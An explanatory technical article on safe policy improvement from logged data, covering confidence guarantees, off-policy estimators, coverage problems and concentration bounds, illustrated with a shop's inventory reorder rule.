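# Safe policy improvement from logged data: certifying that a new policy will not do worse than the one it replaces

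## What the guarantee says and what can break it

Safe policy improvement means replacing a decision rule that already works with one learned from logged data, under a guarantee that the new rule will not do worse. It belongs to offline reinforcement learning, which learns how to act from stored data alone, without trying actions out first. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) explain why such a guarantee is needed. Companies, hospitals and investors have data from their current strategy, and many methods can turn it into a new one, but the manager in charge usually refuses to deploy the new strategy without some assurance about how it compares with the old one.

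Suppose a shop stocks one product and wants to replace its reorder rule. Every evening, the current rule orders enough to bring the stock, including orders in transit, up to 60 units. Unsold units cost money to keep, and the shop loses sales when customers find the shelf empty. Someone has used the shop's sales records, which cover about eight years, to write a more elaborate rule. *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies nearly this case, with a language model writing the candidate rules as readable code.

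The *state* is the information the rule uses to choose an action, here the units on the shelf and the orders in transit. The *action* is the size of tonight's order. A *policy*, π, gives each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. The *reward* is a number that scores each step; for the shop, it is the negative of the day's total holding costs and lost sales.

Later rewards usually count for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so at γ = 0.95 a cost two weeks away counts about half as much as the same cost today. A policy's *return*, J(π), is the sum of its discounted rewards, averaged over everything that chance might do. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, γ, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means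 that this probability depends only on the present state and action. The shop could compute the best rule directly if it knew these probabilities, but it does not know its customers' demand.

The *baseline*, π_b, is the policy that the new one must not underperform, usually the one in use. The *behaviour policy* is the one that generated the *logged data*, a list of records that each hold a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. The two are often the same policy, and Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, define the data as coming from the baseline. But they can differ. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, accept logs from several behaviour policies as long as each recorded run is labelled with the policy that generated it. Huang and colleagues let the manager choose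 a new reference policy each period, which may differ from the one that ran last month. If the old policy was a clerk ordering by feel, the shop first has to estimate it from the log, a problem that *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) addresses. The log is usually easy to collect, since it can come from recording normal operations without changing how anyone decides, as Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*.

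### The guarantee

Write D for the logged data and π for whatever policy the procedure returns after processing D. The guarantee is

P( J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is the failure probability, often 0.05, and ζ is the allowance, the shortfall below the baseline that the user will still put up with. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) calls ζ an admissible performance loss. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the warning that follows from it: ζ is slack, so a policy can meet the condition without improving on anything. Only at ζ = 0 does the inequality mean "not worse" in the ordinary sense. (Petrik and colleagues use the same letter for the opposite thing, an improvement guaranteed on top of the baseline, so it pays to check the sign before comparing papers.)

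The probability 1 − δ is over the logs that could have been collected. The new reorder rule either has a lower return than the old one or it does not, but another run of the same eight years would have brought different customers on different days, and the procedure might have returned a different rule. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) explains that if we drew many complete data sets and ran the procedure on each, we would expect at most roughly a fraction δ of the resulting policies to break the constraint. The guarantee concerns J, which averages over luck after deployment, so a rule with a better J can still have a very bad month.

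δ limits the share of all runs that end in a bad certificate, not the share of certificates that are bad. Suppose a hundred shops each test a rule that is actually worse than their old one, at δ = 0.05 and with no allowance. Around five of them may certify it, and all of those certificates would be wrong. How far to trust a certificate therefore depends partly on how good the candidates tended to be before testing.

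*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) starts from a Bayesian version of the guarantee, in which the log is fixed and the probability is over the environments that remain plausible given that log. A manager may well prefer this version, since the shop has only one log. Unlike the repeated-data version, it requires a prior, a starting judgement of how likely each possible environment is.

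Under either reading, the baseline always qualifies because it is never worse than itself. A procedure that ignores the data and always returns π_b therefore satisfies the guarantee for every δ and every ζ ≥ 0. This gives the shop a *fallback*, which is to keep the old rule when no candidate passes. (The 2019 paper by Thomas and colleagues notes that some applications have no such existing mechanism.) But safety alone cannot show that a procedure is any good. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) accordingly reports a mistake rate, the probability of returning a policy worse than the baseline, separately from an improvement rate, the probability of returning a strictly better one; both are zero for a procedure that always returns the baseline.

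When data are scarce, a real procedure can behave like one that always keeps the old policy. In their 2015 experiments, Thomas and colleagues ran their method on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With 50 recorded runs, the most cautious version of the test never changed the policy. With 900 it found improvements, although the safety guarantee was the same in both cases.

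The guarantee compares two averages of one score, so a policy that is "not worse on average than the baseline" can still do harm. Laroche and colleagues call safety in reinforcement learning an "overloaded term", which other authors use for hazardous exploration or for whether a human can interrupt the system. The guarantee covers neither. Suppose the old rule leaves the shelf empty every Saturday, when customers without cars do their shopping. A new rule that does the same can pass, and so can one that makes Saturdays worse but improves weekdays by a larger amount. If the old rule loses money, a certified replacement may lose almost as much.

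The 2019 paper by Thomas and colleagues considers insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, where the return measures how close a patient's blood sugar stays to the ideal. A new dosing policy could bring blood sugar closer to the ideal on average while causing more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. That policy could satisfy a guarantee on the return alone, so the paper puts a separate limit on these episodes.

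### Three sources of error

The shop wants to know the gain over the baseline, J(π) − J(π_b), in the environment where the new rule will run. Call this G. It has an estimate Ĝ from the log. Two further quantities help to show what lies between them. Let G_log be the true gain in the environment as it was during logging, and let G_∞ be the figure on which the estimator would settle if the same kind of log grew without end. Then

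Ĝ − G = (Ĝ − G_∞) + (G_∞ − G_log) + (G_log − G).

The brackets hold, in order, the error from too few samples, the error from poor coverage and the error from environment shift.

One of the three errors comes from having too few samples. If the records happen to include a freak heatwave, a rule that stocks heavily for hot weeks will look better than it is. More records reduce the heatwave's influence. For an average of independent results, the typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of results, so four times the data halves it. This is the only one of the three errors that is certain to shrink as the shop collects more data of the same kind.

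Poor coverage can break the guarantee. The new rule acts differently from the old one, so it will reach states and choose actions that the log may hardly contain. This problem, called policy-induced shift, is severe in the shop's sales records. The old rule never stocked more than 60 units, so if all 60 sold by three o'clock, the record shows 60 sales whether 65 people wanted the product or 120 did. The value of a candidate rule that stocks up to 100 depends on that difference. Ten more years of records under the old rule would not reveal it, because sales would still be cut off at 60.

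*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states this formally using the concentrability coefficient, C*. For each combination of state and action, there is a ratio of how often the best policy arrives there to how often the behaviour policy does, and C* is the largest of these ratios. While C* is finite, the number of samples that suffices for a near-optimal policy grows in proportion to it, so a larger log helps with actions that the old policy rarely took. When C* is infinite, because the best policy does something that the behaviour policy never did, no algorithm can guarantee to beat the behaviour policy. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, states the same limit but adds "without further assumptions", a qualification that matters in practice. If the shop has recorded how many customers wanted the product each day, including those who left with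 nothing, and assumes that demand does not react to stock, it can work out what any order would have cost, even one it never placed. That assumption may fail, because customers who learn that the shelf is always full might come more often, and records made under the old rule would not include those extra visits.

*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a learned policy can meet unfamiliar states even in an unchanged environment, and that small errors then compound over time. One unusual order leaves the shop with an unusual stock level, which the data covers less well, so the rule is more likely to get the next order wrong too.

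*Environment shift.* The world may change after logging, for example when a competitor closes or the supplier becomes slower. The bracket G_log − G does not depend on the size of the log, and including older records can even make it larger. Thomas and colleagues (2015) assume that the mechanisms behind states and rewards stay the same, and they state that their guarantees are only approximate where those mechanisms change.

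A large log can do harm when conditions have shifted since it was collected, because it makes an estimator more confident. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) includes an experiment with a learner that pools old and new data and ignores the shift between them. Enlarging the old data set while it was still small made the learner rely more on a model that might no longer be right, and its cumulative losses rose. That learner continues to collect data after deployment, so it has some chance to correct itself. A team that certifies a policy once, from the log, has no such chance before it commits. Huang and colleagues address this by treating the gain in replay and the gain in deployment as separate quantities and requiring a margin ξ for the largest difference between them, so that the certificate holds for a whole set of possible futures.

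### Two routes to a certificate

A procedure can test a finished candidate, or it can restrict the learning so that whatever comes out already carries the guarantee.

The 2015 method of Thomas and colleagues relies on a test. It uses one fifth of the recorded runs to find a single candidate policy and the other four fifths to test it. The test computes a *lower confidence bound* on the candidate's return, which the true return falls below with probability at most δ, and compares it with a floor set by the user. If the bound clears the floor, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays. The source of the candidate does not affect the test's validity, so a language model or a consultant could supply it instead of a learning algorithm. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set the floor to an estimate of the initial policy's performance,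 so any error in that estimate affects the comparison with the baseline. Huang and colleagues avoid this by directly bounding the difference in return between the two policies.

Petrik and colleagues object that testing accepts or rejects a policy as a whole. A candidate may be clearly better in the states that the log covers well and doubtful in the rest, and rejecting it then discards the good part too. They would rather use the new policy where the model is accurate and the old one elsewhere.

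Laroche and colleagues build that idea into the learning algorithm. Their algorithm, SPIBB, counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the log. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy must copy the baseline's probability for that action; everywhere else it may optimise. If the shop has rarely ordered 40 units with 10 on the shelf, the new rule will order 40 in that state with the same probability as the old one. The guarantee comes from a theorem, so the shop does not have to hold back any data for a test.

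With this route, the guarantee depends on the proof being correct. Scholl and colleagues examined a relaxed variant of SPIBB that its inventors and later papers had called provably safe. They showed that an assumption in the proof fails in some environments whatever the discount factor, and then repaired one version of the algorithm. They also found that the guarantees that do hold need huge amounts of data to be useful. A held-out test is less vulnerable to such mistakes because it measures the candidate policy and doesn't rely on an argument about how the policy was produced. But if enough candidates are tested on the same data, a bad one will eventually pass.

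The two routes combine well. The learner in *Policy Learning with Abstention* abstains where the better choice is uncertain, the procedure uses the baseline's choice in those cases, and the resulting policy must pass a lower-bound test on separate data. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the procedure's mistake rate stayed at or below 5%. But the routes, whether used alone or together, don't protect against environment shift without an added margin, because the held-out records and the counts both come from the environment before the shift.

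### The shop's numbers

Suppose the shop did record its full demand, including the customers who left with nothing. It splits the eight years into 400 one-week *replay* paths, and it can re-run any reorder rule on a week's demand and add up the costs. (Where outcomes depend on the action, as with patients and treatments, the record can't be re-run this way, and replay has to mean reusing the stored transitions.) For each path, the shop runs both rules from the same opening stock. The per-path gain is the old rule's cost minus the candidate's. Discounting hardly matters over a single week, so γ can be 1.

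Shelf space and prices limit how much the two rules' results can differ in one week, so every gain lies between −10 and 10 in the shop's unit of account. The shop knows these limits before it looks at any results. The observed mean gain over the 400 paths is 2.0 in the candidate's favour, and the shop accepts a failure probability of δ = 0.05.

The example treats the 400 paths as independent. Real weeks are only roughly independent, because a warm spell or a holiday season can last several weeks, so 400 real weeks hold less information than 400 independent ones. In the example, the candidate was also complete before the shop ran it on any of these paths, and the shop is testing no other candidate.

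## Estimating the gain over the baseline from logged data

The shop found its mean gain of 2.0 by re-running both rules on recorded demand. Many organisations cannot do this because their new policy would change the events that the log records. They can instead reweight the recorded runs, fit a model to the log, or combine the two.

### Re-running a policy on recorded inputs

An input is *exogenous* if the policy's actions do not affect it, as with customer demand. Stock on the shelf is *endogenous* because it depends on past orders. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (2022) treats problems with exogenous inputs as a special class of MDP, in which the historical data are sequences of those inputs rather than records of what one policy did.

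Replay takes the exogenous inputs from the record and recomputes everything else. On each simulated day, the shop adds the arriving delivery to its stock, sells the smaller of stock and demand, and carries over what remains. It then uses the new rule to place an order based on the simulated stock level. Suppose 75 customers came on a day when the shop, following the old rule, had 60 units in stock. It sold 60 and lost 15 sales. Under a rule that gave it 100 units, it would have sold 75 and kept 25. One record of demand can therefore be used to score any rule, however much it differs from the old one, as *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) points out.

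A chatbot's log does not show how a user would have replied to a different answer, because it contains only the reply to the old policy's answer. Pasting that reply after the new policy's answer would score a conversation that could not have happened. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes the same difficulty in advertising, where one recommendation affects how a user responds to all later ones and can change how often the user returns. If a car maker's website immediately offers a discount, the visitor may accept quickly or leave for good, while starting with a finance offer may lead to several more visits.

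Some problems are only partly exogenous. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) considers a retailer with stock in New York and Los Angeles. Customers' orders may be exogenous, but which warehouse ships each order depends on where the stock is, so the retailer has to model the shipments.

Even demand may not be perfectly exogenous. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, using a year-long experiment in which a large retailer randomly assigned a new ordering policy to some of about 20,000 products. Exogenous inputs should look the same with and without the new policy. Prices and purchase costs showed no clear difference, but demand and suppliers' delivery times differed by small but statistically significant amounts. Such effects create an error that more weeks of records will not remove.

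The simulated part can also be wrong. In the same deployment, actual order quantities averaged about 70% of the simulated ones, although simulated sales were close to actual sales. Wang and colleagues suggest that practical constraints changed the orders after the policy had chosen them, but did not establish the cause. The shop can look for such problems by replaying its old rule and comparing the simulated stock with the recorded stock.

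### Comparing both policies on the same paths

Like the shop, Huang and colleagues replay the candidate and the reference policy on the same demand paths and average the per-path gains to get Ĝ. With n independent paths, its variance is

Var(Ĝ) = (σ_b² + σ_π² − 2ρσ_bσ_π) / n,

where σ_b and σ_π are the standard deviations of the two rules' costs and ρ is the correlation between them. A week with wild demand is expensive under either rule, so ρ is usually high and the last term removes most of the variance.

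Suppose each rule's weekly cost has a standard deviation of 10 and the correlation between the two costs is 0.92. The variance of a single week's gain is then 100 + 100 − 184 = 16, so its standard deviation is 4, and over 400 weeks the standard error of Ĝ is 4/√400 = 0.2. If the shop had scored the old rule on 400 weeks and the candidate on a different 400, the correlation term would be zero and the standard error would be √(200/400), or about 0.71. Reaching 0.2 would then take 5,000 weeks (almost a century) of records for each rule.

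Pairing removes noise that the two rules share but does not correct bias, so if the demand figures are wrong, the estimated difference can be wrong too.

### Reweighting recorded runs

*Importance sampling* leaves each recorded run as it happened and gives more weight to runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. Write μ for the behaviour policy. A run τ of H steps has probability

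p_π(τ) = d(s₁) · ∏ π(a_t | s_t) · P(r_t, s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

under the new policy, where d is the distribution of starting states, P describes the environment, and the product covers steps 1 to H. Under μ, the formula is the same with μ in place of π. Dividing one by the other cancels d and P, because the environment is the same for both policies. This leaves the weight

w(τ) = p_π(τ) / p_μ(τ) = ∏ π(a_t | s_t) / μ(a_t | s_t).

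Multiplying each run's return R(τ) by its weight and averaging over the log gives an unbiased estimate of J(π), since

J(π) = Σ p_π(τ) R(τ) = Σ p_μ(τ) w(τ) R(τ).

The analyst therefore doesn't need to know how the environment works. If the baseline generated the log, its estimated return is the plain average of the R_i, and the estimated gain is the average of (w_i − 1)R_i.

Importance sampling requires that μ sometimes takes every action that π might take. The shop's old rule fails this condition because it always orders up to exactly 60 units, so any other order has probability zero under μ and the ratio is undefined. An organisation that wants to use the method has to add some randomness to its decisions before it starts collecting the log.

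Two changes can reduce the noise. The *per-decision* version multiplies the reward at step t only by the ratios up to step t, because that reward cannot depend on later actions. Theocharous and colleagues use this version in most of their applications because it is unbiased and has lower variance. The *weighted* version divides by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of runs. This keeps the estimate within the range of the observed returns but adds a bias that fades as the log grows.

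Neither change solves the problem of long runs. Suppose there are two actions at each step, the behaviour policy tosses a fair coin, and the new policy always takes the first action. Each ratio is then 2 or 0, with probability one half each. After H steps the weight is 2^H with probability 1/2^H, and otherwise zero. Its mean is 1, as it should be, but its second moment is

E[w²] = (½ · 2² + ½ · 0²)^H = 2^H.

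The *effective sample size*, which *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) uses in training language models, measures how much uneven importance weights w reduce the usable data. It equals (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly n / E[w²] for a large log. At H = 10 the second moment is 1,024, so the approximation gives 400 runs an effective sample size of 0.39. There is a 68% chance that no run in the log matches the new policy at all ten steps. The ordinary estimate is then zero regardless of the returns, and the weighted estimate is zero divided by zero. The organisation would need 409,600 runs for an effective sample size of 400.

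The estimate uses more of the data when the new policy is closer to the old one. If the new policy chooses the first action with probability 0.6 instead of 1, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and the second moment grows by a factor of only 1.04 per step.

| Steps | Effective size of 400 runs, ratios 2 and 0 | Effective size of 400 runs, ratios 1.2 and 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 385 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 329 |
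| 10 | 0.39 | 270 |
| 20 | 0.0004 | 183 |
| 100 | practically zero | 8 |

The data needed to evaluate even one policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps, which Jiang and Xie call the "curse of horizon." They also note that a weight's second moment is never larger than its maximum. In the coin example the two are equal, so no other weights with the same maximum could have a larger second moment. The per-decision version helps with early rewards, since the weight on a reward at step 3 has second moment 8, but the weight on a reward at step 10 still has second moment 1,024.

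Importance sampling can be unreliable even when the horizon is short. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied 44,894 stroke patients in South Korean hospitals, with only two decision points and six drug treatments. Doctors chose the most common treatment about 35 times as often as the rarest, and the effective sample size was 0.21% of the patients, or fewer than a hundred. Rhee therefore rejected importance sampling for these data.

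Analysts often cap the largest weights. This makes the estimate steadier but biased, and the bias tends to be largest where the new policy differs most from the old one.

### Fitting a model to the log

A third approach predicts the new policy's return from a model fitted to the log. The analyst can fit a simulator and run the policy in it, or estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the new policy afterwards. *Fitted Q-evaluation* estimates Q by repeated regression. Each round predicts the reward plus γ times the previous round's value for the next state, averaged over the new policy's actions there. The analyst then averages the final values over the starting states.

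This avoids multiplying ratios, but it assumes that the regression can represent the true values and that the log covers the states and actions that matter. Where the log has no data, the model extrapolates. In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested a fitted model in an inventory simulator where they knew the new policy's true value. The true value was −428.5, and the model predicted −100.5. Running the fitted model more times would have made the estimate more precise but would not have corrected this error.

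The model that scores a policy should also be separate from the one that produced it. A learning algorithm picks actions with high estimated values, and some of those estimates are too high. Across about 450 training runs, Rhee found that the learners' own estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

### Combining a model with weights

A *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses weighted records to correct it. Let Q̂ be the fitted values, V̂(s) their average over the new policy's actions in state s, and w_{1:t} the product of the ratios up to step t. For one run, the estimate is

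V̂(s₁) + Σ γ^{t−1} w_{1:t} [ r_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − Q̂(s_t, a_t) ],

with V̂ set to zero after the last step. The square bracket is the model's error at step t. If the model is right, this error averages zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the corrections add up, on average, to exactly what the model got wrong. So the estimate is unbiased if either part is correct, but there is no such guarantee when both are somewhat wrong. A good model also reduces the variance, because the weights then multiply small errors and not whole returns.

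A bad model combined with large weights can make the estimate useless. In one *PERRY* experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a standard doubly robust method produced a confidence interval more than 10³¹ wide.

Mandyam and colleagues developed a related method, DR-PPI, that adds synthetic runs. It fits a generative model to half of the log and uses it to simulate the new policy. For every real run in the other half, it takes the reweighted return and subtracts the average return of synthetic runs from the same starting state. The average of these differences corrects the simulated value. The method then swaps the halves, repeats the process, and averages the two results.

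The two synthetic terms cancel on average, so DR-PPI is in effect importance sampling with less noise. A poor generative model does not bias it, but wrong weights do, even when the generative model is perfect. The usual doubly robust estimator is protected against either error alone.

The experiments covered three simulators and a set of hospital records on potassium treatment, where the logged patients received lower doses and the new policy gave higher ones. The intervals were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The last column comes from 50 repetitions, or 25 for HalfCheetah.

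| Setting | True value | Model alone | Interval width, importance sampling | Interval width, DR-PPI | DR-PPI intervals containing the true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inventory | −428.5 | −100.5 | 1,930 | 1,918 | 96% |
| Sepsis | −0.56 | −0.40 | 1.58 | 1.19 | 96% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,975.8 | 1,423.6 | 281.9 | 281.8 | 96% |
| Potassium | 0.746 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 98% |

The intervals are reliable, but the synthetic data clearly helps only in the sepsis simulator. In the inventory problem, the interval is more than four times as wide as the size of the value it estimates, and an interval that wide would rarely justify approving a new policy. Adding the synthetic runs directly to the real ones gave an interval only 55 wide, but it did not contain the true value.

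Mandyam and colleagues recommend using either DR-PPI or importance sampling with bootstrapping, whichever gives the narrower interval. They leave a rigorous rule for choosing between them to later work. Choosing between two 95% intervals after seeing their widths can reduce the actual coverage below 95%.

### Checking the log

*Logging probabilities.* Importance weights divide by the logging probabilities, so errors in those probabilities make the weights wrong. A system that randomises its decisions can store the probabilities, but otherwise the analyst has to estimate them. Mandyam and colleagues used the inventory simulator to test the effect of such errors. The behaviour policy chose each of 11 actions with equal probability, about 9%. Shifting ten of these probabilities by one percentage point reduced the share of DR-PPI intervals containing the true value from 96% to 90%, and shifting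 them by two points reduced it to 82%.

Sales records are *censored* when they stop at the stock level, as the shop's do at 60 units. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) warns against treating such records as an unbiased measure of demand. If the shop did so, a rule that stocks 100 units would appear to add storage costs without adding sales, and replay would undervalue it. Rules that stock less are easier to score. On a day when 60 units sold out, a rule that stocks 50 would have lost exactly ten more sales, whether 65 or 120 customers came. If the cost per lost sale is fixed, the shop can calculate the difference in cost without knowing the full demand.

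Censoring is a harder problem when today's demand depends on yesterday's, because missing information about demand on a sold-out day also makes the next day's demand harder to predict. *Offline Dynamic Inventory and Pricing Strategy* (2025) shows that to identify the best policy, the log must contain runs of stockouts as long as those the policy would cause. If that policy could cause five stockouts in a row and the log never has more than three, the data cannot identify it.

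*Unrecorded causes.* Suppose a clerk hears about a street festival and orders extra stock. The log shows a large order followed by heavy sales, but not the festival, so an estimator may attribute sales caused by the festival to the order. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists the assumption that rules this out, *sequential exchangeability*. It requires that, given the recorded history, nothing unrecorded influences both the action and the outcome. This holds if a known program chose every action from recorded information, perhaps with some random variation. If people chose the actions, the log alone cannot confirm the assumption, and the analyst may need a guarantee that allows for a range of hidden causes.

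Recorded causes can also bias the estimate. In the stroke data, fitted Q-evaluation first estimated a gain of 0.0069 over the doctors (p = 0.048). Also penalising early deterioration in the reward raised the estimate to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Rhee suspected that the reward partly measured how ill patients had been on arrival. After subtracting the outcomes predicted from their initial condition, the estimate fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). Rhee estimated that this adjustment can also remove up to about 27% of a real treatment effect, but the apparent gain had fallen by 75%. The 0.0101 result had scored strongly on a standard test for unrecorded causes, because severity was recorded and the test did not cover bias in the reward.

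### When the log cannot settle a candidate

The analyst should also check coverage, often called *overlap*. Steier recommends setting a minimum level in advance. If coverage falls below that level, the organisation should report an interval for the policy's value and delay deployment until it has more data.

Shekhar and Howard (2026) use auction logs in *Support-aware offline policy selection for advertising marketplaces* to show that the total number of records is a poor guide to overlap. They studied the reserve price, the lowest price at which a platform will sell an advertising space, by replaying 19 pricing rules, including the existing one, on a log of 53.3 million auctions. If the recorded highest bid reached the new reserve price, the platform received the larger of that price and the original payment. Otherwise it received nothing. No rule lowered a reserve price, so the replay never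 needed the result of a sale that the old price had blocked.

The best rule raised revenue by 47.7% in replay, with a lower bound of 40.7% after allowances for uncertainty and lost sales. Seventeen rules were clearly worse. The remaining rule had a lower bound of 28.6%, so it comfortably beat the existing prices in replay, but the data did not show that it was worse than the best rule. Shekhar and Howard labelled it "unresolved" and kept it for further testing.

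The log contained little data for comparing similar rules. If two rules give the same results except in a narrow band of bids, only auctions in that band can show which rule is better. For a typical pair of rules, about 0.05% of the auctions fell there. The median rule had 225 bids within one price unit of its reserve price. When the analysis penalised rules for having so few bids in that window, only two showed a certified gain. Widening the window to 200 units raised the number to 18, although the estimated gains had not changed. Whether most of the rules were certified therefore depended on a window width that the analyst had to choose.

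The replay also assumes that bidders would not react to the new prices. This is especially doubtful for the leading rule, which raises the reserve price only if the highest bid is at least 100 units above the old reserve. A platform that must announce its reserve price before bidding starts could not use this rule, and setting the price afterwards gives advertisers a reason to bid less. The rule gained 43.9% on 10.6 million later auctions, almost as much as before, but that test also kept the recorded bids fixed. Shekhar and Howard therefore recommend testing the rule in a live experiment rather than deploying it immediately.

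## Turning the estimate into a pass-or-fail test

The shop's candidate beat the old rule by 2.0 a week in replay, but it may have been lucky in those 400 weeks. To allow for luck, the shop can subtract a confidence radius from the estimate and switch rules only if the resulting lower bound is high enough. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas and colleagues, describes a procedure that uses such a test. The procedure picks one candidate using a fifth of the recorded runs (the training part), then uses the rest (the test part) to check the candidate's lower bound against the user's floor.

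For each policy it considers, the candidate search predicts the lower bound that the test part would give, using the mean and spread of the training runs but the number of runs in the test part. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest estimated return. If none is predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound. This tends to favour candidates that stay fairly close to the old policy, because their importance weights vary less. The search ranks policies with weighted importance sampling, which is biased, but the bias can't break the guarantee because the ranking only decides which policy goes to the test.

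With few training runs, the search often finds a policy that looks excellent on those runs and then fails. Thomas and colleagues reduce this problem by blending the candidate with the old policy. In an equal blend, an action that the old policy takes 40% of the time can have a probability anywhere from 20% to 70%. They choose the strength of the blend by cross-validation within the training part. On the Mountain Car task, this method reduced the number of runs needed to certify an improvement under the strictest bound from 900 to 400.

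### Why the candidate needs fresh data

If a procedure tests two policies on the same data and returns either one that passes, its chance of a wrong certificate can be as high as 2δ. A real search compares far more than two. Suppose the shop writes twenty rules, each slightly worse than the old one, and the estimated gains have independent errors with a standard error of 0.2. The best-looking rule would show a gain of about 0.37 on average, while a standard 5% test requires only 0.33, and the shop would approve a worse rule about 64% of the time. If it instead picked the best-looking rule and tested it on new weeks, the luck that made the rule look best would not carry over, and the chance would return to 5%.

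Splitting the data leaves a larger radius, because the runs used for training can't help to shrink it. The shop doesn't need to split, because its candidate was complete before any replay, so all 400 weeks can go to the test. If it had to learn the rule from the same weeks, training on one-fifth of them would leave 320 for testing and give a radius of 1.52, by the formula below. Training on half would leave only 200 and give a radius of 1.92, so a gain of 2.0 would barely pass the test.

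Closely related records must also not be divided between the two parts. In work on bank advertising, Theocharous and colleagues kept all of a user's visits in the same file. Otherwise a policy could learn a person's habits from one visit and score well on the next because of them. They used three files: one for training, one for choosing among successive versions of the policy by their lower bounds, and one for the final bound. The shop could similarly split its records into long stretches of time, since neighbouring weeks share weather and holidays.

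### Bounds that hold at any sample size

A *concentration inequality* limits how far an average of independent results is likely to lie from its true mean. *Hoeffding's inequality* uses only the number of results and their possible range. For n results between 0 and b, the radius is

b · √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

The resulting bound has an error probability of at most δ for every n, whatever the shape of the distribution. But its radius is proportional to b, and importance-weighted returns can have an enormous range. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, illustrate this with 100,000 runs of a simplified Mountain Car task, each up to 20 steps long. The unweighted returns lie between 0 and 1. After weighting, their average was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion because the weight is a product of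 up to 20 ratios. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 on the new policy's expected return, which can't be negative.

The *empirical Bernstein inequality* also uses the sample variance, and the part of its radius that depends on the range shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Its bound was still far too low, at −129,703.

The 2015 solution was to truncate the large values. It replaces each weighted return X with Y, the smaller of X and a cap c. Lowering some values can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of Y is also a lower bound on the mean of X. The range is now c. Applying the empirical Bernstein inequality to Y gives the bound

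Ȳ − √( 2 s² ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where Ȳ is the average of Y and s² its sample variance. If the cap is too low, Ȳ loses much of the true mean. If it is too high, the last term grows. In the Mountain Car example the best cap was around 100, and the method gave a bound of 0.154, not far below the average of 0.191.

The cap must not depend on the runs it applies to, so Thomas and colleagues choose it using one twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) compares this with an earlier method by Léon Bottou and colleagues, which sets the largest importance weights to zero, using the fifth-largest weight in the data as the cutoff. The earlier method's bound is only approximate, because the inequality requires a range fixed in advance.

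Truncation also deals safely with actions that the old policy never took. No recorded run contains such an action, so the estimate leaves out whatever the candidate would earn from runs that do. Since no return is below zero, this omission can only make the estimate too low, and the lower bound remains valid. Poor coverage can therefore lead the test to reject a good candidate, but not to accept a bad one.

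### Approximate bounds

*Student's t-test* subtracts t · s/√n from the average, where s is the standard deviation of the results and t is about 1.65 for a large sample at δ = 0.05. It does not use the range of possible results, and it assumes the average is normally distributed, which is only approximately true.

The *bootstrap* uses the recorded results as a stand-in for the true distribution. It draws n results from the record with replacement, averages them, repeats this 2,000 times, and takes the lower bound from the low end of these averages. Thomas and colleagues use a version called BCa, which corrects for bias and skew.

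They compared the three kinds of bound on simulated data with a long upper tail, like that of importance-weighted returns. In 100,000 trials at each sample size from 20 to 2,000, the truncation bound was never wrong. The t-test's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in larger ones, while the bootstrap's stayed around 5% throughout. In Thomas's later version of the experiment, the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%.

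In this work, a procedure is "safe" if its guarantee relies only on the environment being an unchanging Markov decision process, possibly with partly hidden state. It is "semi-safe" if the guarantee also needs one further assumption that is false but reasonable. Thomas and colleagues argue that real environments seldom meet the basic requirement anyway, so with thousands of runs, assuming that the average is normally distributed may be the smaller error. This defence is fair for a large log but weaker for thirty runs, and the failure of the basic requirement doesn't make the normality assumption more accurate.

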